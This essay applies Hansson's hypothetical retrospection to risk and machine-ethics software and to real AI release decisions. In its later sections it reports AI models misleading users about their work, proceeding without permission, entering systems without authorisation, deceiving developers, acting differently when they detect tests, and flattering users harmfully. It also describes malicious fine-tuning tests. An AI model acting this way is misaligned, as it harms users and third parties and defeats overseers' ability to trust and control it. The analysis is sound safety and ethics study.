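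Baron and Hershey suggest that an outcome draws attention to the arguments on one side. For example, a death on the operating table makes the operation's 8 per cent risk of death stand out. This sounds very much like the seriousness that Hansson hopes for. Someone who had hardly thought about the risk will judge better after imagining the death, but someone who had already given it proper weight will now give it too much.

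People also tend to see an event as more predictable once they know that it happened. This is called *hindsight bias*, and it has featured in more than 800 scholarly works, according to a review, *Hindsight Bias* (2012). Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, reports the classic experiments. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probability of four possible endings. Those who were not told the ending put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent, compared with 57 per cent among those told that the British had won. Over all the events that Fischhoff used, being told that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The least likely outcomes gained the most in relative terms.

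FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication from 2021 with 890 participants (*d* = 0.60) and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025.

Fischhoff's students believed what he told them about the war, whereas a decision-maker knows that she is only imagining a branch, so she may be less prone to hindsight bias. But if she is prone to it, Hansson's search makes the problem worse, because it leads her to improbable accidents. After picturing the attack on the clinics in detail, a company might feel that it should have expected the attack and forget that it had put the probability at 5 per cent.

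In a footnote, Fischhoff adds that placing possible outcomes in the past rather than the future did not change how likely people thought they were. Veinott and colleagues likewise attributed the effect of premortems partly to assuming that the failure had definitely happened. Looking back may therefore help mainly because people suppose that the outcome has happened, and imagining themselves at a later time may add little.

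### Choosing what is easy to excuse

A person makes a *defensive decision* if she chooses an option because it is easier to excuse, even though she thinks another is better. Hansson asks instead for a morally acceptable choice, but a manager who imagines herself at an inquiry may confuse the two. Hansson's short version for risk managers, to make a decision they can defend "also if an accident happens", is especially easy to misuse because it leaves out the patients who suffer if the company holds back its model and no accident happens.

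In nine experiments, Lewis and Simmons (*Prospective Outcome Bias*, 2020) found that people tend to choose what they expect to feel good about afterwards. They also found that people expect to feel better about a cost if success follows, even if the cost did not bring it about. As a result, people pay more to raise their chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent than from 10 to 20 per cent.

Their model of what someone will pay is

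(1 − *w*) × (gain in expected value) + *w* × (final expected value),

where *w* is the weight she puts on how things will probably turn out. Suppose the prize is $10 and *w* is 0.2. Both improvements are worth $1. She would pay 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = $2.60 for the first and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = $1.20 for the second.

A developer could misdirect its safety budget in the same way. Suppose it is about to release two models and can afford to improve the filter on only one. The work would cut the chance that attackers get past the first model's filter from 20 to 10 per cent, or past the second's from 90 to 80 per cent. If a successful attack on either model would do the same harm, the two improvements are equally valuable. But the developer will probably look back on the first with satisfaction, while the second will probably look like wasted money. Lewis and Simmons ruled out regret aversion as the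 explanation, so the developer could agree with Hansson that predicted regret is a poor guide and still make this mistake.

Telling people to ignore the outcome doesn't help much either. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely, compared with 10.8 without the instruction. Keeping the outcome from some of the people judging would probably work better. A developer could give one group the evidence and the list of options with no imagined future, and give other groups the same material with one future each. The convergence seminars already divided people by scenario, so they would only need to add the group with no imagined future. If the groups grade an option differently, they can look for the reason and ask whether it was available at the time of the choice.

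Baron and Hershey, in their account of outcome bias, point out that some arguments, such as that the decision-maker should have gathered more information, are equally true after a good outcome and a bad one. This suggests that the group should check any such reason by asking whether a complaint that seems strong after an attack would still be serious in the branch where nothing went wrong. The complaint that the decision-maker ignored the tester's report would pass this check, but the complaint that they should have known criminals would choose this month would not.

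The developer should also look back from branches in which the release went well. This probably carries little risk of making people complacent, since Keysor and colleagues found that students who imagined success were no more confident than those who did an unrelated task, though the experiment was small. Because imagining failure leads people to blame outside causes, it seems sensible to require them to name, for each imagined failure, at least one thing the developer itself could have done differently, and to make somebody responsible for doing it. Nobody has tested these measures on decisions about releasing AI.

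The audience and the timing also matter. In a 1999 review of research on *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it makes people think more self-critically only under particular conditions. People need to learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves, and their audience needs to be well informed, have views they cannot guess, and care more about how they decided than about the result. People who already know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already made up their minds mostly look for justifications. A developer would therefore gain more from facing outside reviewers before it sets a launch date than from rehearsing its defence afterwards with its own lawyers.

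## Software that applies the procedure

A computer program could apply the same rule to every branch, and so avoid the outcome bias that affects people. Someone would first have to write that rule, because Hansson gave no steps for comparing branches. Simon Kolker, Louise Dennis, Ramon Fraga Pereira and Mengwei Xu wrote one in 2023, in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. They work on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. Hansson's framework appealed to them because it handles uncertainty without requiring a particular moral theory, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right.

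### Arguments and attacks

The user gives the program a list of options, the branches that could follow each one, and the probability of each branch. She also specifies what matters morally, either by giving a fact a *utility*, a number that other gains or losses may outweigh, or by declaring the fact forbidden.

For each branch, the program produces an argument that the option was acceptable even though it led there. A branch of another option *attacks* this argument if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

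- Did this branch break a moral principle that the other branch did not?
- Was breaking that principle more probable under this option than under the other?

The question about probability takes into account what the decision-maker knew when she chose. For utilities, the program checks whether the other branch turned out better and whether the other option's expected utility was at least as high.

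Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a free holiday in Hawaii. Someone who loses the toss can still defend her choice, because although she ends up without even an apple, the toss gave her a good chance of something far better. If she takes the apple, she has no reply to the objection that she could have won the holiday by tossing the coin. Kolker and colleagues put the apple and the holiday in different *utility classes*, so that they don't have to say how many apples a holiday is worth. Anything in a higher class outranks everything in a lower one.

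The program then scores each option:

acceptability = 1 − (total probability of the branches whose arguments fall to an attack).

It chooses the option with the highest score. The coin scores 1 and the apple 0.

### Recommending a book

The main test case is an automated university library. A student logs on the night before a test. The other students began revising a month ago, and the library's records show that they all borrowed the same book. The library can recommend the book, which means using the other students' data, or ignore the records.

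If it recommends the book, there is a 60 per cent chance that the student reads it. She has a 70 per cent chance of passing if she does and a 30 per cent chance if she doesn't. Her overall chance of passing is therefore 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 per cent, against 30 per cent if the library ignores the book. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the other students discover how it used their data. This gives eight branches after a recommendation and two after ignoring the book. In one of those two, with a probability of 0.7, the student fails. (One passage of the paper gives this figure as 0.3, but its decision tree has 0.7.)

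The researchers tried five settings. The scores below follow from the program's rules.

| What matters | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (+1) | 1 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), discovery (−1) | 1 | 0.3 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), discovery (−5) | 0.51 | 1 | Ignore |
| Discovery, in a higher class than passing | 0.95 | 1 | Ignore |
| Passing (+1), misuse of data forbidden | 0 | 0.3 | Ignore |

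When only passing matters, the program finds fault with one branch, in which the library did not recommend the book and the student failed. A recommendation would have made her more likely to pass. Counting discovery as −1 lowers the expected utility of recommending from 0.54 to 0.49, which is still above the 0.3 for not recommending.

When discovery has a utility of −5, the expected utility of recommending the book falls to 0.29, just below that of ignoring it. The student who fails no longer has a successful complaint. The paper's text mentions only the attacks on branches where the other students find out, which would leave recommending with a score of 0.95. Its algorithm also generates attacks on two branches where the student fails and nobody finds out, which lowers the score to 0.51.

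That choice depends on a difference of 0.01. The program also accepts probabilities in words, with "almost certainly not" meaning between 2 and 12 per cent. If the chance of discovery were described only in those words, the library's better option would be unclear, because it changes at 4.8 per cent.

In the last setting, the library may not misuse data at all, as data protection law might require. Recommending the book breaks this rule in every branch, so it scores 0. The student who fails can still complain on grounds of utility, so ignoring the book scores 0.3. Read literally, the printed algorithm cancels attacks that point in opposite directions, which would raise the score for ignoring the book to 1 but leave the choice the same. Kolker and colleagues treat this as a dilemma in Hansson's wide sense.

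Once the rule is in place, it hardly matters how much the student needs the book. Even if she had a 99 per cent chance of failing without it and a 99 per cent chance of passing with it, ignoring the book would score 0.01, which is still more than 0.

### When the program repeats expected value

If the user enters a single class of utilities and no forbidden states, the program always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, ties aside. An attack succeeds only if it comes from an option whose expected utility is at least as high as the target's, so no attack on the best option succeeds, and that option scores 1. Every other option scores less, because its worst branch must be worse than the best option's best branch.

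The first three library settings therefore calculate expected utility and add an explanation. With the payoffs from the clinics example, the program would likewise score general release at 1, and restricted release and holding back at 0, even though general release was only slightly better than restricted release on average. After an attack on one of the forty clinics, the program's output would be that the company was wrong not to release the model to everyone, because general release would have done more good if the model had been harmless.

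Kolker and colleagues chose Hansson's method partly to escape the faults of expected utility, but their software avoids those faults only when the user adds something else, such as a forbidden act or a second moral theory. They also claim a benefit for users, who can understand the result because the arguments resemble the way people justify themselves to one another. This seems plausible, but neither of their papers tests it on users.

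### Stealing insulin

Many decisions consist of several steps, and an early step may make sense only because of a later one. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, a 2025 paper by the same researchers, extends their method to such decisions. Its planner compares *policies*, plans that specify what to do in every situation at every time. It works out each policy's possible histories from a description of what each action can lead to, then produces an argument for each history.

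The planner can use several moral theories at once, and users can rank them or leave them equal. A lower-ranked theory cannot attack a policy that a higher-ranked theory prefers. The planner scores each policy by its *non-acceptability*, the probability of ending in a history that some theory successfully attacks, and chooses the policy with the lowest score.

The test case is an old puzzle about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. In a simple version, his next delivery is two hours away and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his chance of surviving both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies, and a 10 per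 cent chance that both die.

If each death counts as −10, waiting has an expected utility of −8.4 and stealing −5. A utilitarian would therefore tell Hal to steal, while someone who thinks stealing is always wrong would tell him to wait. When the two theories rank equally, waiting scores 0.84, because the utilitarian objects whenever Hal dies. Stealing scores 1, because it breaks the rule in every history, so Hal should wait. The answer would be the same even if Carla had plenty of insulin to spare and taking some were sure to save him, since stealing would still score 1.

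The researchers ran their experiments on a longer version, with a decision every ten minutes and a delivery after 200 minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each step and Carla a 10 per cent chance. The police have a 20 per cent chance of arresting Hal, after which he can only wait. He can also leave Carla money. A large sum has a 70 per cent chance of covering the cost of the insulin, and a small sum has a 10 per cent chance.

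| Moral theories | Policy chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Both equally, and a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, and a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal, leaving the large sum | 0.147 |

One can roughly reconstruct these scores. Hal seems to get the insulin only if he avoids arrest and survives two steps, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. The ban on stealing adds exactly 0.128 to the score of 0.109. If compensation makes the theft acceptable, the ban applies only in the 30 per cent of cases where the money falls short, and it adds about 0.038.

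This explains why the ban stops Hal in the two-hour version but not here. In the short version he steals at once, so he is certain to break the rule. Here he will probably die or be arrested first, and the planner counts only the histories in which he steals. But the likelihood that he will die first hardly makes his plan to steal more acceptable.

The objection behind the score of 0.109 must come from outcomes in which Carla dies. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* suggests that the score comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but under the program's questions nobody could fault him there for the sake of his own welfare, because no other policy gave him a better chance. Stealing therefore seems to give Hal about a 13 per cent chance of being saved and to carry about an 11 per cent chance of killing Carla. The paper says the choice to steal matches intuition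 because Hal's life is in greater danger, but many people would say it is wrong for him to save himself by taking something that Carla will probably die without.

The researchers also tested a version with a budget for ordinary costs, so that a moral policy can't keep a machine from doing its job. Without a budget, for example, a program that manages a company's investments might give money to charity until the company went bankrupt. Among the policies within the budget, the planner chose the one that was best for Carla.

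These calculations took between 44 and 59 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. The problem was small, though, with only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner had to examine at least 243 of them. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the researchers recommend the planner for small problems that deserve close moral scrutiny. Kolker has published the code as *MoralPlanner*, under the user name sameysimon. It can generate random test problems in which the number of states is

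1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ᵀ,

where *T* is the number of steps and *k* is the number of available actions multiplied by the number of results each can have. With two actions, two results for each and twenty steps, that comes to about 1.5 trillion states. The insulin case avoids this growth because many courses of events lead to the same situation.

### Adding up probabilities

When no option is acceptable in every branch, Hansson would limit the worst violation. Kolker and colleagues instead describe his advice as maximising acceptability in the most probable branches, and their program adds up the probabilities of those branches. The program therefore accounts for how likely an option is to lead to a successful complaint, but not for how serious the complaint is.

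Suppose a care robot's makers have promised its owner never to disclose her medical records. She faints, and the robot can send the records to her daughter, a doctor who will know what to do, or wait for the owner to wake up. If it waits, the owner has a 1 per cent chance of dying. The program has two rules, one against disclosing the records and one against letting her die when help was available. Only Hansson's rule uses degrees of violation, and the degrees in this example are invented.

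| Alternative | She recovers | She dies | Worst violation | Program's acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the records | 1 | Cannot happen | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.99 |

Sending the records breaks a promise in every branch, so it scores 0. Waiting leads to a successful complaint in only 1 per cent of cases, so it scores 0.99 and the program selects it. Hansson's rule selects sending the records, because breaking a promise of privacy is a much smaller wrong than leaving the owner to die. If waiting deserves a 5 even when she recovers, because the robot still risked her life, his rule still selects sending them.

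The program in effect uses the 1 per cent twice, first to determine whether a complaint succeeds and then to discount the successful complaint because the branch is improbable. For Hansson, the low probability can help excuse the choice, but if the excuse fails, the violation counts in full.

A user could try to correct the program by ranking the rule about death above the rule about privacy, as the 2025 version allows. The robot would then send the records, but it would also send them if the chance of death were one in a billion, because any difference in the higher-ranked theory blocks every objection from the lower one. The program can treat two wrongs as equally serious, or one as infinitely more serious than the other, but it can't represent anything in between.

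Adding up probabilities corrects one weakness in Hansson's formula, which ignores how many branches contain a violation. A compromise would be to multiply each violation by its probability and add the results. For the robot, this gives 1 for sending the records and 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 for waiting, so it would wait unless letting the owner die was more than a hundred times as bad as breaking the promise. That may well be true, but somebody would have to estimate how much worse it is, and Hansson's rule was attractive partly because it avoided such numbers.

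### What people still have to supply

In the 2023 version, a person has to list every branch and its probability. The search Hansson calls for, to find the futures in which a choice is hardest to defend, therefore happens before the program runs. The later planner generates the histories itself, but a person still has to describe the possible actions and their results.

Both versions also judge a choice only from the end of each branch, whereas Hansson allows viewpoints along the way. Kolker and colleagues ask whether a machine may ignore having made someone unhappy if it has compensated her by the end. The 2023 program records forbidden acts earlier in a branch, so it would detect a broken rule, but it might miss a harm that somebody later repaired.

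Utility classes cause trouble when a valuable prize is improbable. If the holiday outranks any number of apples, the program will give up a lifetime's supply of apples for the smallest chance of the holiday. The researchers admit that this is much harder to justify than giving up one apple for an even chance of it. Improbable dangers cause the same trouble. In the library setting where discovery outranks passing, the program would still ignore the book if the chance of discovery were one in a million. Harsanyi's objection to maximin applies here too.

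The researchers concede that their way of combining moral theories is fairly simple and can produce solutions that suit neither theory. They also do not allow for uncertainty about the utilities themselves. A user unsure whether to give discovery a utility of −4 or −5 would have to run the program with both, and would get opposite recommendations.

Kolker and his co-authors do not appear to have published a further version since 2025. The code in *MoralPlanner* includes two types of moral theory that their experiments did not use, maximin and "ordinal", the second of which presumably ranks outcomes without measuring the gaps between them. Both might help users who can say which outcomes are worse but not by how much, though the final score would still be a sum of probabilities.

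*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) proposes a different design, for machines such as household robots, that avoids such sums. Each argument represents one person's reason for or against an act, and the outcome depends on whether somebody's reason is strong enough to defeat the opposing ones. The number of reasons on each side makes no difference, so a hundred people's mild annoyance could not outweigh one person's serious injury.

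This is closer to Hansson's concern with the worst violation. In the system that Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use, an order of preference among the arguments determines which of two conflicting arguments prevails. Someone has to decide that order, just as Hansson's decision-maker has to decide which violations are worse.

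## AI release decisions judged by what was known at the time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent English. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The feared flood of fake text did not come that year, and some people concluded that the caution had been silly. Hansson's method instead judges the decision by what was known in February, when nobody had much experience of how people would misuse such a model. Each stage gave OpenAI a chance to check for misuse. Researchers had to wait nine months for the full version, which was a real loss but one that OpenAI could explain to them. By this method, the staged release looks defensible regardless of whether the flood came.

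Judging later releases this way requires evidence of what the developer knew, and it matters when that evidence was written. OpenAI explained its April 2025 GPT-4o update a week after launch, when it already knew the launch had gone wrong, so it may have remembered the warnings as clearer than they were. It published its tests of the gpt-oss models on the day it released them, before anyone could know the outcome.

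None of the developers appears to have used hypothetical retrospection, so the verdicts are reconstructions that readers can dispute. A choice passes if the developer's best answer leaves nobody with a serious complaint. Complaints from people who went without a model and from people whom a model harmed are considered equally.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to an OpenAI post copied on Longterm Wiki. OpenAI changed the model's personality and helpfulness from time to time, and on 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a new version to all users. It could have stayed with the old version or kept testing the new one with a small group.

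OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and checked the update. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them using several signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this addition and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited *sycophancy* (excessive flattery and agreement).

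Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its guidelines for its models discouraged it, but none of the launch checks tested for it. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' unease should outweigh the positive test results and user feedback, and it chose to launch the update.

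The decision to release the model is hardest to defend if a user with an eating disorder asks for encouragement to keep starving herself, the model gives it, and she ends up in hospital. OpenAI could have foreseen such a conversation, since it already tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health.

OpenAI has a fairly good defence. The testers' remarks were vague, the figures were favourable, and the company could watch for trouble and restore the old version within about a day. If any vague unease could stop a launch, OpenAI might never improve the model.

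This defence is weak because people tend to like being flattered, so favourable ratings were poor evidence that the update was not sycophantic. Suppose OpenAI initially puts the chance that the update is seriously sycophantic at 5 per cent. If trial users would like 90 per cent of good updates and 90 per cent of sycophantic ones, their approval leaves that chance unchanged. If testers would feel uneasy about 20 per cent of good updates and 60 per cent of sycophantic ones, their unease triples the odds from 1:19 to 3:19, raising the chance to about 14 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how testers' vague unease can be better evidence than a precise approval score.

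Waiting would also have done little harm. Users would have kept the version they already had and gone a few weeks without some improvements to its memory and knowledge of recent events. OpenAI could have explained that delay to any of them much more easily than it could explain to the woman in hospital why it did not first ask the testers what felt wrong.

The launch was therefore not defensible, though the violation was limited because OpenAI could reverse the launch. The verdict might be less severe if testers had felt the same unease about most earlier updates, because OpenAI would then have had a reason to discount it. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt this way.

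By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that *Bloomberg* had found the updated model would produce affirmations for a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and undertook to block launches over a model's behaviour even when the figures look good. Because OpenAI expressed this regret after seeing the outcome, it does not count in judging the original decision to release.

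### The gpt-oss models of August 2025

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It could instead have offered the models only through its own computers, where it could still withdraw them, or not released them at all. Because users can retrain published weights, testing the models as OpenAI had built them would not have been enough.

OpenAI therefore tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called malicious fine-tuning, in which the researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break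 into a practice system. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" threshold.

OpenAI also compared its retrained model with others and published the results in the model card, the document describing gpt-oss and its tests. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss-120b without being retrained itself. An internal advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field.

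Each comparison makes up for a weakness in the other. A developer that looked only at what was already available could approve ten releases in a row, each 10 per cent more capable than the best existing open model, and the last would be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as capable as the open model used in the first comparison. A fixed limit such as High stops this, but on its own it would let a developer publish a model much more capable than any existing open model, as long as the new model stayed under the limit.

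The release is hardest to defend in the branch where someone retrains a downloaded copy in 2027, with a technique that did not exist in 2025, and uses the retrained model to make a biological weapon. The victims' families could say that OpenAI knew copies would last forever but tested only what it could get the model to do in the summer of 2025.

OpenAI can answer that it used its own training tools, which were better than most attackers', and that a group with better techniques in 2027 would probably apply them to a newer open model. Both claims are predictions, but they were reasonable in August 2025. OpenAI can also say that it let outsiders examine its method. METR (2025) saw an early draft of the study and reviewed how OpenAI had done the retraining and the tests. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether publishing the weights was a good idea, so OpenAI can cite the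 review in support of its method but not its decision to publish.

Withholding the models would have disadvantaged some people. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company could run gpt-oss on its own machines, and a student could study how it works internally. But if existing open models were nearly as capable, the hospital and the student could have used one of those with little loss. The existing models made the release less valuable as well as less dangerous, at least in biology, where the comparison applies.

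Publishing the weights and holding them back were both defensible for the two dangers that OpenAI tested, so Hansson's rule permits either. The rule would not have permitted publishing them after testing only the unmodified model, even if the model had turned out to be just as harmless, because OpenAI could not have said what attackers could do with it.

METR published its review on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. The final outcome is still unknown because the copies remain in circulation.

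### Access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, many of them makers of widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

General release would have been very hard to defend. Attackers would have got the model on the same day as the people repairing the software, and a company whose systems they broke into could ask why Anthropic had not given the defenders a few weeks' start. Holding the model back completely could also have turned out badly. An attacker could have used another developer's model to find an unrepaired flaw that Mythos Preview would have found, and shut down a power company. Anthropic could tell the company's customers that it was afraid of misuse, but they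 could reply that it could have let a few trusted engineers use the model.

Restricted release is hardest to defend to those whom Anthropic left out. Suppose attackers break into the computers of a small hospital that was not given access to the model. If they used a flaw in a common operating system, Anthropic can say that it gave the model to the makers of that system so that customers like the hospital would receive the fix. That answer fails if they used a flaw in a booking program that a local firm wrote for the hospital, because nobody with access to the model had any reason to look at that program.

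The choice of organisations therefore needs its own justification. It is reasonable to choose organisations because many people depend on their software, but not because they are the biggest customers. Deciding who could use the model also gave Anthropic some power over whose systems would be safe, and a firm whose larger competitor was on the list might fairly complain.

Restricting access was defensible if Anthropic chose the organisations mainly for the protection they could pass on to others, and if people outside the group had some way to ask for help. If Anthropic neglected either condition, restricted release was still better than the other two alternatives, but it involved a violation that Anthropic could have avoided.

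### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put a model called GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to a Reuters report carried in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not do so. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

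The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the story. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But according to the article, it was less honest than its immediate predecessor about which actions it had taken and more inclined to proceed without permission, sometimes by using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

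OpenAI had recent reasons to take both faults seriously. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The danger that GPT-6.1 Astra would access systems without authorisation was therefore much more than a mere possibility.

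OpenAI could also have restricted the release. In June the US government had asked it to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Choosing customers works well when the danger comes from the people using a model, as with Mythos Preview, but less well when it comes from the model's own conduct, because an honest customer can give the model an ordinary task and find that it has broken into somebody else's system. Limiting what the model could access would have addressed this danger more directly. For example, OpenAI might have offered the model to everyone for writing, without access to outside tools.

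Here is one set of grades for the four alternatives, with 0 meaning fully acceptable.

| Alternative | Who has the strongest complaint | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|
| General release | The owner of a system that the model entered without permission | 3 |
| Selected customers only | The same owner, though such cases would be rarer | 2 |
| Everyone, but without outside tools | A user whom the model misled about its work | 1 |
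| Holding back | A user who had to manage with an older model | 0 |

*General release.* OpenAI could tell the owner that most tasks would go well and that many people would benefit. But the owner had not agreed to anything, and OpenAI would have a very poor defence because its own tests had found, before the release, that the model showed this fault more than the previous one did.

If OpenAI had released the model to *selected customers only*, fewer people would have used it, and OpenAI could have watched them more closely. There would have been fewer victims, but OpenAI would have had no better answer for any of them. The grade is lower than for general release only because close monitoring might stop an intrusion early.

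If the model were released to everyone but without outside tools, it could no longer enter other people's systems, but it could still tell a user that it had checked every figure in a report when it had not. A 0 might be fairer if OpenAI had warned users clearly and they had accepted the risk.

Holding the model back needs as hard a look as the other options. Suppose a charity with two employees had hoped that the new model would take over its accounts, and one of them instead worked through every weekend in October. Her loss was real, but OpenAI can point out that she still had GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, dates to the week before. She lost only the improvement, and OpenAI planned to build later versions from the same underlying model. OpenAI can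 add that the ability she wanted most, doing long tasks unwatched, was what made the model's faults dangerous. If the model misreported what it had done with the charity's money, she might not have found out for months.

That seems a complete answer, so holding back was defensible. If the third alternative also deserves a 0, OpenAI could have chosen that instead.

The answer would be weaker if GPT-6.1 Astra had been a medical model, if users had had no alternative, or if OpenAI had shelved the model over a trivial fault. Neither Japan Today's report nor Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives test scores, so outsiders can't check how serious the two faults were.

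OpenAI lost a launch shortly before its annual developer conference, and Jackson mentions users who promised to switch to Anthropic's models. These losses make it less likely that the decision was a publicity stunt, but they don't bear much on whether it was right, since a company can do something defensible for a poor motive. Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but that no private company should be the one making it. That objection is to letting private companies make such decisions, and showing that OpenAI got this one right doesn't answer it.

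Shelving one model also does not justify continuing to offer another. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created false identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result less alarming, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. A developer that runs a model on its own computers decides every day not to withdraw it, so findings like these reopen the question of release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the stronger protections GPT-6 Astra launched with, but it dates from 3 September and could not take the institute's findings into account.

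OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports its tests on the next version, is dated 17 November, only seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. Outsiders cannot tell which without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests, and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra has to be justified separately.

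### What expected value and maximin would have recommended

Neither of the other two rules gives a clear answer in every case, partly because nobody outside the companies has the figures.

| Decision | Hypothetical retrospection | Expected value | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching the GPT-4o update | Not defensible | Too close to call | Keep the old version |
| Publishing gpt-oss | Defensible, like holding back | Cannot be calculated | Hold back, or a tie |
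| Restricting Mythos Preview | Defensible on two conditions | Probably restrict | Restrict or hold back |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Defensible | Probably hold back | Hold back, or a tie |

For the GPT-4o update, this example uses the invented 14 per cent chance of serious sycophancy and assumes that another week of testing would have settled the matter. Launching at once then had the higher expected value if the harm from a sycophantic update would be less than about six times the benefit of a good one in that week (0.864 ÷ 0.136 ≈ 6.3). Most flattered users lose very little, but a few could lose a great deal, so the average harm might be above or below that threshold. Hypothetical retrospection favours waiting more clearly because it focuses on those few. A supporter of expected value could object that this lets one imagined patient outweigh small benefits to hundreds of millions of people.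 The objection is weak here because those people would only have had to wait a week for the benefits.

Maximin also favours keeping the old version, but since it ignores probabilities, it would do so even for an update that every tester loved.

The gpt-oss decision shows how little a careful capability test can contribute to an expected value. If publishing the weights raised the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in a million, the expected number of deaths was one. If it raised the chance by one in ten thousand, the expected number was a hundred. Wallace and colleagues measured what the retrained model could do, which suggests that the increase was small, but we can't determine from their results which figure is closer to the truth. Outsiders can largely judge from OpenAI's documents whether it tested what it should have. This makes hypothetical retrospection easier to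 apply here than an expected-value rule, and also more lenient. If the true figure was a hundred deaths, the release may have done more harm than good on average and still have been defensible.

Maximin considers only the worst outcome of each option, so it has trouble with decisions in which the worst can happen anyway. Whether it opposes publishing gpt-oss depends on how one describes the outcomes. It seems certain to oppose publishing if every payoff is measured against holding back, as in the clinics' case, where holding back always scored 0. If the company instead scores the state of the whole world, the worst outcome of holding back gpt-oss is that somebody makes the weapon with another open model. That is as bad as the worst outcome of publishing it, so maximin ranks the two options equally. The same could be true of GPT-6.1 Astra, since GPT-6 Astra might cause the same disaster. With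 Mythos Preview, maximin might even favour restricted release over holding back, if repairs made by the selected organisations would prevent the worst attacks.

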